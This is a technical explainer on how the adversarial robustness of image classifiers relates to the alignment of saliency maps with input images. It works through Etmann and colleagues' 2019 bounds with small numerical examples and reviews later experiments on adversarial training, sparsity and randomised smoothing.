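# Adversarial robustness and the alignment of saliency maps with input images

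## Robustness, saliency maps and the case of a linear classifier

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "lion" or "container ship", to keep its prediction when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. A saliency map is a picture of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output. Robust classifiers tend to have saliency maps in which a person can make out the original image, while the maps of ordinary classifiers look like noise. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because a saliency map lines up more closely with its image the further the image lies from the boundary where the prediction changes. They proved this relationship for the simplest linear classifiers and found that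 in neural networks it holds on average, but much less reliably for single images.

### Small changes that alter a prediction

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. This list can be treated as a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers. A photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 at the size most networks take. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called the logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

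Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that ordinary photographs lie surprisingly close to such boundaries. For every network and image they tried, they found a second image, hard to tell from the original by eye, that the network misclassified. They also produced a set of altered pictures that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, labelled "ostrich" regardless of what the pictures showed. Changes of this kind are called adversarial perturbations.

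The direction of an adversarial perturbation matters far more than its size. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimated the length of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, it averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image vector.

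Linear classifiers, which only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, have the same weakness. Szegedy and colleagues attacked three of them on MNIST. An average distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool the least regularised one, close to the figure for their small neural networks. A heavy penalty on large weights raised that distortion to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the linear nature of neural networks is the main cause of their vulnerability. A weighted sum over thousands of pixels can change a lot when every pixel changes slightly in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The linear case is therefore a reasonable place to begin.

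The best-established defence is adversarial training. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the perturbation, within a set budget, that most raises the network's loss (its measure of error). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the resulting networks are still quite vulnerable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing ImageNet classifiers trained this way. The best of them, Swin-L, classifies 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.3% when a strong set of attacks may move each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. A ResNet-101 scores 71.0% and 42.2%. After a decade of work, networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision" (Salvatore, Fort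 and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

### Gradients that look like the image

Saliency maps come from a separate line of work, on explaining predictions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but near any given image a linear function approximates its logit. The weights of that function are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit changes as each pixel's value changes. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because the probability of a class can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. They dropped the signs of the gradient for display. Below,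 "saliency map" means the gradient of the predicted class's logit with its signs intact.

Saliency maps from ordinary networks don't align well with the input image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) shows one for a photograph of a gazelle and calls its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still warns that raw maps tend to be noisy.

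Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018, presented at ICLR 2019) that adversarial training changes this. They plotted gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and a reduced version of ImageNet, only scaling and clipping the values for display. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would recognise, while those of the ordinary networks had no coherent pattern. The researchers judged the likeness by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory". They used the gradient of the loss, which mixes the gradients of all the logits, so their pictures are similar to the saliency maps defined above but not the same.

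Tsipras and colleagues based their explanation on the features a model relies on. They considered data in which one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and a great many others are each very slightly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, but an adversary who shifts every feature a little can reverse the average. They proved that in this setting no classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can exceed 19% under attack. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely on the one dependable feature, which gives it 95% accuracy with or without the attack. They saw something similar in linear classifiers trained to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on weakly informative pixels, which adversarial training left out.

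From this they concluded more broadly that robust models are more aligned with human vision, since people also ignore tiny changes to pixels. Later evidence limits that claim. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the resemblance peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set a given classifier against another, its answers matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer at least 85% of the time. Those images were chosen to be hard for the classifier in question. On the same set, 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images agreed with people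 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The argument from features explains well why the noise disappears. However, it gives no particular reason why the gradient at an image should look like that image, and it doesn't quantify the resemblance.

### Robustness and alignment in the linear case

Etmann and colleagues began with two definitions. The robustness of a classifier F at an image x is the length of the shortest change e that alters the prediction:

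ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) }

Here ‖e‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and "inf" means the smallest value that the lengths approach. So ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier can be very robust at an image that it misclassifies. This makes ρ different from robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size.

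For most networks ρ is impractical to compute exactly. For a linear classifier with two classes it takes a few lines. Let z be the vector of weights and let the score be the inner product

Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩ = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + xₘzₘ

The classifier predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to z. Adding e to the image changes the score by ⟨e, z⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is never larger than ‖e‖ · ‖z‖, and it reaches that size only when e points along z or directly against it. To reach the boundary, e has to cancel the whole score, so its length must be at least |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖, and a step of that length straight along the line of z is enough. Hence

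ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖

The second definition is the alignment between an image and its saliency map ∇Ψ(x):

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

With more than two classes, Ψ is the logit of the predicted class. The gradient of the linear score ⟨x, z⟩ is z, and substituting it into the formula for α gives the formula for ρ, so the two are equal at every image.

Geometry makes the equality easier to see. If δ is the angle between x and z, then ⟨x, z⟩ = ‖x‖ · ‖z‖ · cos δ, and so

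ρ(x) = α(x) = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

For an image of a given length, both quantities are largest when x and z are parallel, meaning the weights are a scaled copy of the image or of its negative. Both are zero when x and z are at right angles. Neither depends on the length of z, so doubling all the weights doubles the score but does not change the image's distance from the boundary.

For a two-pixel image x = (3, 4) and weights z = (4, 3), the inner product is 12 + 12 = 24 and z has length 5, so ρ = α = 24/5 = 4.8. The image also has length 5, so cos δ = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−3.84, −2.88), which moves the image to (−0.84, 1.12), where the score is zero. The first pixel value is now negative, which a real image file might not allow. The definition of ρ ignores such limits, so an attacker who has to respect them may need a larger change.

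This equality is weak evidence about neural networks. It is an identity, and Etmann and colleagues took the definition of α from the formula for ρ. A linear classifier also has the same gradient everywhere, so it has one saliency map for all images, and that map cannot resemble a dataset of different pictures. A neural network's gradient changes from image to image, so each map can resemble its own image, but the proof does not cover this case.

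### Adding a bias

Even within the linear family, the equality depends on the boundary passing through the origin. Most classifiers add a constant b, the bias, which makes the score ⟨x, z⟩ + b. Mathematicians call such a function affine. The gradient is still z, so α stays as it was, but the boundary has moved. The closed-form distance that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used in their attack is now

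ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖

For the same two-pixel image, the equality can fail in both directions. With z = (4, 3) and b = −20, the score falls from 24 to 4. The saliency map is as well aligned with the image as before, but the boundary is now only 0.8 away. With z = (4, −3) and b = 20, the map is at right angles to the image, so the alignment is zero, yet the bias alone puts the image at a distance of 4 from the boundary.

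| Weights z | Bias b | Alignment α | Robustness ρ | Upper bound on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (4, 3) | −20 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| (4, −3) | 20 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last column comes from the triangle inequality, which Etmann and colleagues used to tie the two quantities back together:

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖z‖

Both biased examples satisfy the bound. It is exact for b = 20, but for b = −20 it allows 8.8 when the true distance is 0.8. Because it is only an upper bound on ρ, it cannot show that a well-aligned classifier is robust. For affine classifiers, the triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, so ρ and α never differ by more than |b| / ‖z‖. In both examples they differ by exactly this maximum, which is 4. How well alignment indicates robustness therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the weights.

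Etmann and colleagues gave a second way to absorb the bias, by shifting the image. At the shifted point ξ = x + (b / ‖z‖²) z, the alignment equals the robustness at x. For z = (4, 3) and b = −20, that point is (−0.2, 1.6), and the alignment there is 0.8, the same as the robustness at x. Most modern networks are affine within small regions of the input space, and the bias reappears as an error term when the argument is extended to them.

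### What alignment measures

Alignment is a length between zero and the length of the image. It equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the image and its saliency map only if the image has length 1 and both have a mean of zero. Unless images are scaled to the same length, a brighter image can score higher than a dimmer one at the same angle to its map.

The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a saliency map that is a perfect negative of the image, dark where the image is bright, gets the same score as a perfect copy. In the example, z = (−4, −3) and z = (4, 3) both give 4.8.

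α also depends on how the pixels are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two MNIST networks with identical weights. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel and had an adjusted first-layer bias to compensate. The two networks had the same predictions and gradients, but the pixel-by-pixel products of gradient and input differed. The numerator of α is the sum of these products, so α changes too. For example, if 1 is subtracted from both pixels of (3, 4) and a bias of 7 is added to compensate, the classifier's output is still 24 and ρ is still 4.8, because the image and the boundary have moved together, but α drops from 4.8 to 17/5 = 3.4. Normalising a dataset usually involves both a shift like this and a change of scale. A uniform change of scale is less troublesome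 because it multiplies ρ and α by the same factor, but raw values can't be compared between datasets that use different scales.

MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background, and black is stored as zero, so the saliency map's values in the black area add nothing to the inner product. But empty space can matter a lot, because the gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. The map's values there still count in the divisor, so a model's reliance on missing ink lowers its alignment. If we add a third, black pixel to the example, the image becomes (3, 4, 0). We give that pixel a weight of −12, so that ink there counts against the predicted class. The inner product is still 24, but the weight vector now has length 13 and α falls to about 1.85. Without a bias, ρ falls with it, as it should, because raising the empty pixel from 0 to 2 is now enough to bring the score down to zero.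 The saliency map still accurately shows what the classifier uses, and its alignment is low only because it does not look like the image.

For reasons like these, Etmann and colleagues warned against equating alignment with interpretability. But they expected the two to rise together for most kinds of image, provided the alignment increases in the regions that distinguish the classes. Their experiments did not test this expectation, because they measured only alignment and robustness and had no human judges.

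## The 2019 experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

Etmann and colleagues extended the argument from linear classifiers to neural networks, using the fact that most image networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. They worked out when robustness and alignment should still agree, then trained 23 networks and measured both.

### Splitting a logit into two parts

These networks combine weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The space of images therefore divides into regions within which no unit switches on or off, and in each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

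In a network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the input to every unit, so the same units stay on and every logit doubles. A function that scales this way is called positively homogeneous, and by Euler's theorem it equals the inner product of its input and its gradient, Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩. This has the same form as the linear score, except that the weights, ∇Ψ(x), depend on the image.

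Biases add a remainder β:

Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩ + β(x), where β(x) = Σ bₖ · ∂Ψ(x)/∂bₖ

The sum runs over all the biases bₖ in the network, each weighted by how fast the logit changes with it. β also includes the running averages used in batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network. β is constant within each region.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved the same decomposition. They observed that in practical networks the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases. They also showed that a gradient may not depend on a bias at all, since any change to the bias of a network's last layer leaves the gradient unchanged. Such a change also leaves α unchanged, although it can move the decision boundary a long way. The decomposition is still in use, and *Hidden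 Activations are not Enough I* (2026) treats it as an exact identity.

### The distance to the nearest rival class

A network predicts a class because its logit is higher than all the others, so what matters for robustness is the gap between logits. Let i be the predicted class and j a rival. If both logits were affine everywhere, the shortest way to close the gap would be to move the image against the difference of the two gradients, and the gap would shrink at a rate equal to the length of that difference. Dividing the gap by the rate gives the distance to the boundary with class j. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the linearised robustness:

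ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψⁱ(x) − Ψʲ(x)) / ‖∇Ψⁱ(x) − ∇Ψʲ(x)‖

Two other groups had derived similar formulas in 2018. For two classes, *Dynamics to decision* (2026) uses the same first-order distance and calls it the "linear robustness radius". The formula's value ρ̃ equals the true distance ρ if the affine region around the image extends at least as far as the boundary. The region usually doesn't extend that far, so experiments are needed to determine whether ρ̃ is a good substitute for ρ.

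Etmann and colleagues next reduced the many classes to two, the predicted class and the rival that gives the minimum above. They subtracted the rival's logit from the predicted one and called the gradient of the difference g†. While the ordinary saliency map g shows what raises the score of the predicted class, g† shows what separates that class from its nearest rival. The binarised alignment applies the earlier definition to g†:

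α†(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩| / ‖g†‖

If the network has no biases, the gap between the logits is exactly ⟨x, g†⟩, so ρ̃ and α† are equal at every image, however irregular the network is elsewhere.

The ordinary α doesn't have this property, even without biases. Suppose that near the two-pixel image (3, 4) a network's two logits are 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 and x₁ − x₂ + 1. At the image they equal 20 and 0, and the difference of their gradients is g† = (3, 4), which has length 5. So ρ̃ = 20/5 = 4, while α† = 5 and α = 4.8. If we subtract 6x₂ from both logits, the gap between them stays the same everywhere, and so do all predictions, probabilities and distances. But the saliency map of the predicted class is now (4, −3), which is at right angles to the image, so α is zero. The usual training loss also depends only on the gaps, so it doesn't directly rule out such a shift.

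### Bounds on robustness

With biases, ρ̃ and the two alignments come apart, and the second theorem in the paper limits how far. Write β† for the difference between the constants of the two logits, and put a bar over a gradient that has been scaled to length 1. Then

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖ ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖ḡ† − ḡ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

The term |β†| / ‖g†‖ is the part of the distance that the biases could account for. The term ‖x‖ · ‖ḡ† − ḡ‖ allows for the angle between the ordinary saliency map and the binarised one, scaled by the length of the image. In the example before the subtraction, β† = −4 − 1 = −5, and the chain of inequalities is 4 ≤ 5 + 1 ≤ 4.8 + 1.41 + 1.

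Both inequalities give only upper bounds on robustness. If the error terms are small, a robust network has to be well aligned, but if they are large, the inequalities permit a robust network with low alignment, such as the example after the subtraction, where α = 0 and ρ̃ is still 4. As in the affine case, they always permit a well-aligned network to be fragile. The error terms can easily be large, because the term with ‖x‖ is based on the worst possible direction for the image. Etmann and colleagues therefore presented the inequalities as an account of how alignment and robustness can diverge.

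The proof contains a sharper statement, which is an equality:

ρ̃(x) = |⟨x, ḡ†⟩ + β† / ‖g†‖|

Therefore, ρ̃ and α† never differ by more than |β†| / ‖g†‖. An image can be farther from the boundary either because g† lines up better with the image or because the constant β† is larger relative to the length of g†. Only better alignment makes the map look more like the image, and alignment cannot exceed the length of the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a looser bound on robustness of the same form, the length of the image plus a ratio of biases to gradients.

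A third theorem absorbs β† by shifting the image along g† to a new point ξ, as in the affine case. It bounds ρ̃ by the alignment at ξ plus a term for the angle between two gradients. The bound is informative only if ξ stays close to the image and the saliency map at ξ points in nearly the same direction as g†.

### Training and attacking the networks

To compare networks that differ in robustness, Etmann and colleagues trained them with double backpropagation. This method adds a penalty to the usual loss L, so that training minimises the average of

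L + λ · ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small gradient means that small changes to the image barely affect the loss, which makes attacks harder. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name comes from the second round of differentiation that the penalty requires, because the training procedure has to differentiate a quantity that is already a gradient.

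For MNIST, they trained 16 copies of a small network with three convolutional layers, each for 200 passes through the data. They used values of λ from 10 to 180,000 and stopped there because the models began to degenerate at higher values. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, and trained it for 35 more passes at each of seven penalty strengths, from 10⁴ to 10⁷ in steps of half a power of ten. Neither range includes zero, so every network in the comparison was trained with some penalty.

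They then created 1,000 adversarial examples per model from validation images and used three attacks to estimate ρ. The simplest attack searches along a straight line in the direction of the loss gradient until the prediction changes. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to look for the closest adversarial example. The length of any successful perturbation is an upper limit on the true distance, so an attack that finds shorter ones gives a better estimate. The last two attacks consistently found shorter perturbations than the line search. The researchers also computed ρ̃, which requires one gradient per class, or 1,000 for each ImageNet image.

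The 2019 experiments compared each network's median alignment with its median robustness, using medians rather than averages because the line search sometimes produced extreme values.

### Medians and single images

On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness, regardless of which attack was used to estimate robustness. The growth appeared to be faster than proportional. On MNIST, median alignment also rose at first, but it levelled off once median linearised robustness reached about 2.4. The most robust MNIST networks reached about 3, with little further gain in alignment.

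The linearised robustness ρ̃ was a good substitute for the real distance. Across 1,000 validation images, it correlated tightly with the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, on both MNIST and ImageNet. Both measures are approximate, but ρ̃ is calculated from the gradients at a single point, while the attack uses a search. Their correlation therefore makes it unlikely that the mismatch described below comes from a poor measure of robustness.

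Among individual images in an MNIST network, those with a higher ρ̃ also had a higher α. In the ImageNet networks, the two had no visible correlation at any penalty strength. Photographs with well-aligned saliency maps were therefore not noticeably closer to or farther from the boundary than other photographs in the same network.

The alignment is the absolute value of ⟨x, ḡ⟩, the inner product of the image with its saliency map scaled to length 1. In the ImageNet model, the median of this inner product before taking the absolute value was approximately zero, so about half the images had a saliency map slightly closer to their photographic negative than to the photograph. When values centre on zero, the median of their absolute values measures how widely they spread. For example, the values −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 have a median of 0 and a median absolute value of 10. Multiplying all five by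 ten leaves the median at 0 but raises the median absolute value to 100. The median alignment on ImageNet rises with robustness, which shows that more robust networks have a wider spread of inner products, in both directions.

The summary "more robust networks have better-aligned saliency maps" is true of the typical size of the inner product, but it suggests a stronger finding than this one. The finding does not mean that the maps come to resemble their images with light and dark the right way round, or that alignment improves most for the images furthest from the decision boundary.

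### How nearly linear the networks are

Etmann and colleagues examined the terms of their bounds to find out why the results differed between the datasets. For every network, they measured how much of each upper bound came from alignment and how much from the error terms. They also compared the median size of the linear part ⟨x, g†⟩ with the median gap between the two logits.

| As robustness rises | ImageNet | MNIST |
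|---|---|---|
| Share of α† in the tighter bound | Rises from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 | Starts as nearly all of it, then falls strongly |
| Share of α in the looser bound | Rises about sevenfold | Roughly constant |
| Share of the alignment at ξ in the third theorem's bound | Rises | Roughly constant |
| Linear part relative to the gap between logits | Rises from about 0.4 to almost 1 | Close to 1 until ρ̃ reaches about 2.4, then falls below 0.5 |

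The paper's body text mistakenly describes the rise from 0.4 to almost 1 as an MNIST result. The plot's caption and the slides that Etmann and colleagues presented in June 2019 both label it as an ImageNet result.

They think robustness and alignment are more strongly linked the closer the network is to locally linear. ImageNet is a hard problem, so an accurate network for it must be very non-linear, and the link is weak for single images. They conjectured that the penalty restricts such a network and makes it more like the linear toy example. Alignment would then rise both because robustness rises and because the link strengthens, which would account for the faster-than-proportional curve. MNIST is easy, and a small network for it starts out nearly linear. The penalty seems to have had the opposite effect on this network and to have increased the constant β†. Past a median ρ̃ of about 2.4,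 the gain in robustness and the weakening of the link roughly cancel, and alignment stops rising.

This account is convincing for MNIST. The share of the linear part drops sharply at about the point where alignment levels off. The equality for ρ̃ also leaves few other explanations, because if an image moves further from the boundary and g† aligns no better with it, the constant must account for the increase.

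The ImageNet half is harder to accept as it stands. Etmann and colleagues noted that their observations there also held for the binarised alignment. But in a network where α† supplies 0.85 of the bound, the bias term is only about 18% of α†. If that ratio held for individual images, ρ̃ and α† could differ by no more than about 18%, and should correlate closely in the most robust networks. The shares describe whole sets of images, so there is no outright contradiction, but they cannot explain how individual images behave.

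"Linear" is also a loose word for what the researchers measured. A ReLU network without biases satisfies ρ̃ = α† exactly, yet its gradient can still change sharply from one region to the next. The slides more accurately call the property homogeneity. The decomposition shows which term grew, but not why training enlarged the constants on one dataset and the linear part on the other. Etmann and colleagues left that question open.

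### Limits of the design

Every network was made robust through double backpropagation, and the researchers called for tests of other methods. The abstract of Etmann's later doctoral thesis, on the University of Bremen's page *Christian Etmann*, again mentions only networks trained this way. Within each dataset, a single setting, λ, changed the networks' robustness and their other properties together. Any property that the penalty steadily increases will rise with robustness across these networks, so the trend in the medians cannot show that robustness itself improves alignment.

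The comparison between datasets has a similar weakness. The MNIST network was small and had no batch normalisation, while ResNet50 is deep, uses batch normalisation throughout and had been trained on ImageNet before the penalty was added. Any of these differences might contribute to the contrast that Etmann and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task.

They did not report the networks' accuracy. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust by the definition of ρ, because it has no boundary to cross. A strong penalty usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and without the figures a reader cannot tell how much of the gain in robustness came with a loss of accuracy. They also reported no repeated training runs, so the variation between networks trained with the same λ is unknown. The ImageNet trend is based on only seven networks.

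Etmann and colleagues measured all distances with the Euclidean norm and suggested that another norm might give different results. Much adversarial training instead limits the change to each pixel, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that such training produces sparse saliency maps. Etmann and colleagues also showed selected maps from their most and least robust ImageNet networks, but did not ask anyone to rate them.

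## Later experiments with other training methods and other measures

The 2019 experiments used one method to make networks robust and one norm to measure distance. A 2020 experiment applied almost the same measure of alignment to adversarially trained networks. Alignment rose clearly on small colour photographs but hardly at all on handwritten digits. Other studies looked at related properties of the gradient. They explain these properties less by the distance to the decision boundary than by how smooth the network is and what real images have in common.

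### Measuring alignment after adversarial training

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on six datasets. Their training attack limited the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. They divided α by the length of the image to get |cos δ|, which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on brightness. They measured robustness as the size of perturbation at which the network misclassifies half of the test images. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as zero robustness, so a network can't score well by giving every image the same label.

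Two of the datasets are artificial, one made of points on two concentric spheres and the other of noisy pictures of large and small squares. The others are MNIST, the 3s and 5s from MNIST, CIFAR-10, and chest X-rays labelled for a lung disease. The researchers trained five networks per setting. They also repeated the adversarial training with six or seven attack budgets per dataset and measured the correlation between alignment and robustness across these networks.

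| Dataset | Alignment, ordinary training | Alignment, adversarial training | Correlation of alignment with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.818 |
| Squares | 0.022 | 0.151 | 0.870 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.591 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.656 |
| MNIST | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10, the 2019 trend also held with a different training method and norm. Alignment roughly quadrupled, robustness nearly tripled, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%. On MNIST, robustness more than tripled, but the rise in alignment was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Adversarial training sometimes makes gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust, so the researchers also ran an attack that needs no gradients. On MNIST, this attack succeeded with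 somewhat smaller perturbations than the gradient attack, but they were still more than twice as large as those needed for the ordinary networks.

The difference between digits and photographs resembles the one Etmann and colleagues found between MNIST and ImageNet. They had compared a small network with a deep one, but Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used versions of the same 18-layer network, ResNet-18, for both datasets, which makes network size a less likely cause. However, they switched off batch normalisation for MNIST and left it on for CIFAR-10, which could still contribute to the difference.

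This is a partial replication. The researchers averaged over images instead of taking medians. They stored black as −1 instead of 0, which changes α, so the MNIST figures aren't comparable with those from 2019. They also computed correlations across whole networks, so their result doesn't address the lack of a link across single images on ImageNet.

The cosines are also very small. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014. The ordinary networks score below that, and the adversarially trained ones score about twice that, an angle of 88 degrees. A saliency map can show an object's outline clearly and still be almost at right angles to the photograph, because the light and dark sides of an edge largely cancel in the inner product. α therefore measures only a small part of what people see in these maps.

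Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also computed the binarised alignment, which uses the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival. Adversarial training raised it from 0.008 to 0.029 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.036 to 0.030 on MNIST, so this alignment can't explain why the MNIST networks became much more robust. The gain could come from the biases, as it seemed to in 2019, or from the curvature of the network. In 2019 the linearised distance had correlated tightly with the distance found by a Carlini–Wagner attack, but in this study the two were close for only a minority of datasets and training methods.

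### The direction of the nearest rival image

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues argued that the gradient of a robust network lines up better with another direction, the one from the image to the closest image of a rival class. Their reasoning avoids the problem of the bias. Take an affine classifier with weights z and bias b, and two images x and x′ that it correctly places on opposite sides of the boundary. Adding their distances to the boundary gives

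ρ(x) + ρ(x′) = ⟨x − x′, z⟩ / ‖z‖ = ‖x − x′‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between z and the difference of the images. The bias appears in both distances with opposite signs and cancels. With z = (4, 3), x = (3, 4) and x′ = (1, 2), the distances always add up to 2.8. A bias of −20 divides this into 0.8 and 2, and a bias of −17 divides it into two equal halves.

For a neural network, the equation holds only if one affine function describes the logits around both images and each image's nearest boundary is the one between the two classes. The researchers did not expect real data to meet these conditions exactly. Finding the closest rival image is also hard, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they trained a network to generate images of a requested class and searched its output for the one nearest to the original. On a version of the squares dataset, where the true direction is known, the cosine similarity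 between the estimated and true directions was 0.66.

Adversarial training raised the alignment with this estimated direction from 0.008 to 0.041 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.075 to 0.181 on MNIST. On MNIST, this alignment had a correlation of 0.897 with robustness, compared with 0.185 for alignment with the image itself. On the chest X-rays, the correlations were 0.280 for the estimated direction and 0.656 for the image. The MNIST result suggests that the gradient may resemble the image only as much as the difference between the image and its nearest rival does.

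### How the norm shapes the map

In October 2026, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* gave a theoretical reason why training against ℓ∞ attacks produces sparse saliency maps, in which most values are close to zero. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Near an image with gradient g, the most damaging change moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient value. The score then changes by

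ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₘ|) = ε · ‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the ℓ1 length of the gradient. Training against an ℓ∞ attack therefore penalizes the ℓ1 length, while training against a Euclidean attack penalizes the Euclidean length. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a Euclidean length of 5, so a Euclidean attack can do equal damage with either. Their ℓ1 lengths are 5 and 7, so an ℓ∞ attack does less damage with the sparse gradient, (5, 0).

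The theorem makes this argument precise for networks with two layers of weights that sort inputs into two classes. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without limit, and the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates, the best solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of the average ℓ1 length of its gradients and a measure of its complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard procedure only for certain loss functions, and it does not extend to deep networks.

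The researchers therefore tested deeper networks. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ perturbation budgets and five random seeds, and measured existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarial training reduced the gradients' ℓ1 norm and pushed more of their entries below fixed thresholds. Even a small budget had this effect on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy.

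Shrinking a gradient is enough to put more of its entries below a fixed threshold, so the researchers also measured Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's overall size. It compares the ℓ1 length with the Euclidean length and runs from 0, when all entries are equally large, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The gradient (5, 0) scores 1 and (3, 4) scores about 0.03. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget. Neither adversarial training with Euclidean attacks nor a stronger penalty on the weights raised it.

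These findings bear on the 2019 suggestion that another norm might give different results. The norm of the attack clearly changes the form of the saliency map, but a map's sparsity doesn't determine its alignment. If a map is zero outside some set of pixels, α can't exceed the length of the image within that set. For an evenly bright image and a map confined to a tenth of its pixels, that limit is about 32% of the image's length. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues reached only 3%, so a map could be very sparse and still be better aligned than theirs. Settling the question would require measuring α in networks trained on the same data with each norm.

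### Robustness from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust without training it on adversarial examples. It starts with an ordinary network f, usually trained on noisy images, and replaces its output at an image x with the average output over many noisy copies:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel

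A small change to x barely shifts the distribution of these noisy copies, so the average can't change much. The average scores determine a Euclidean distance from x within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. In practice the average is estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. A larger σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

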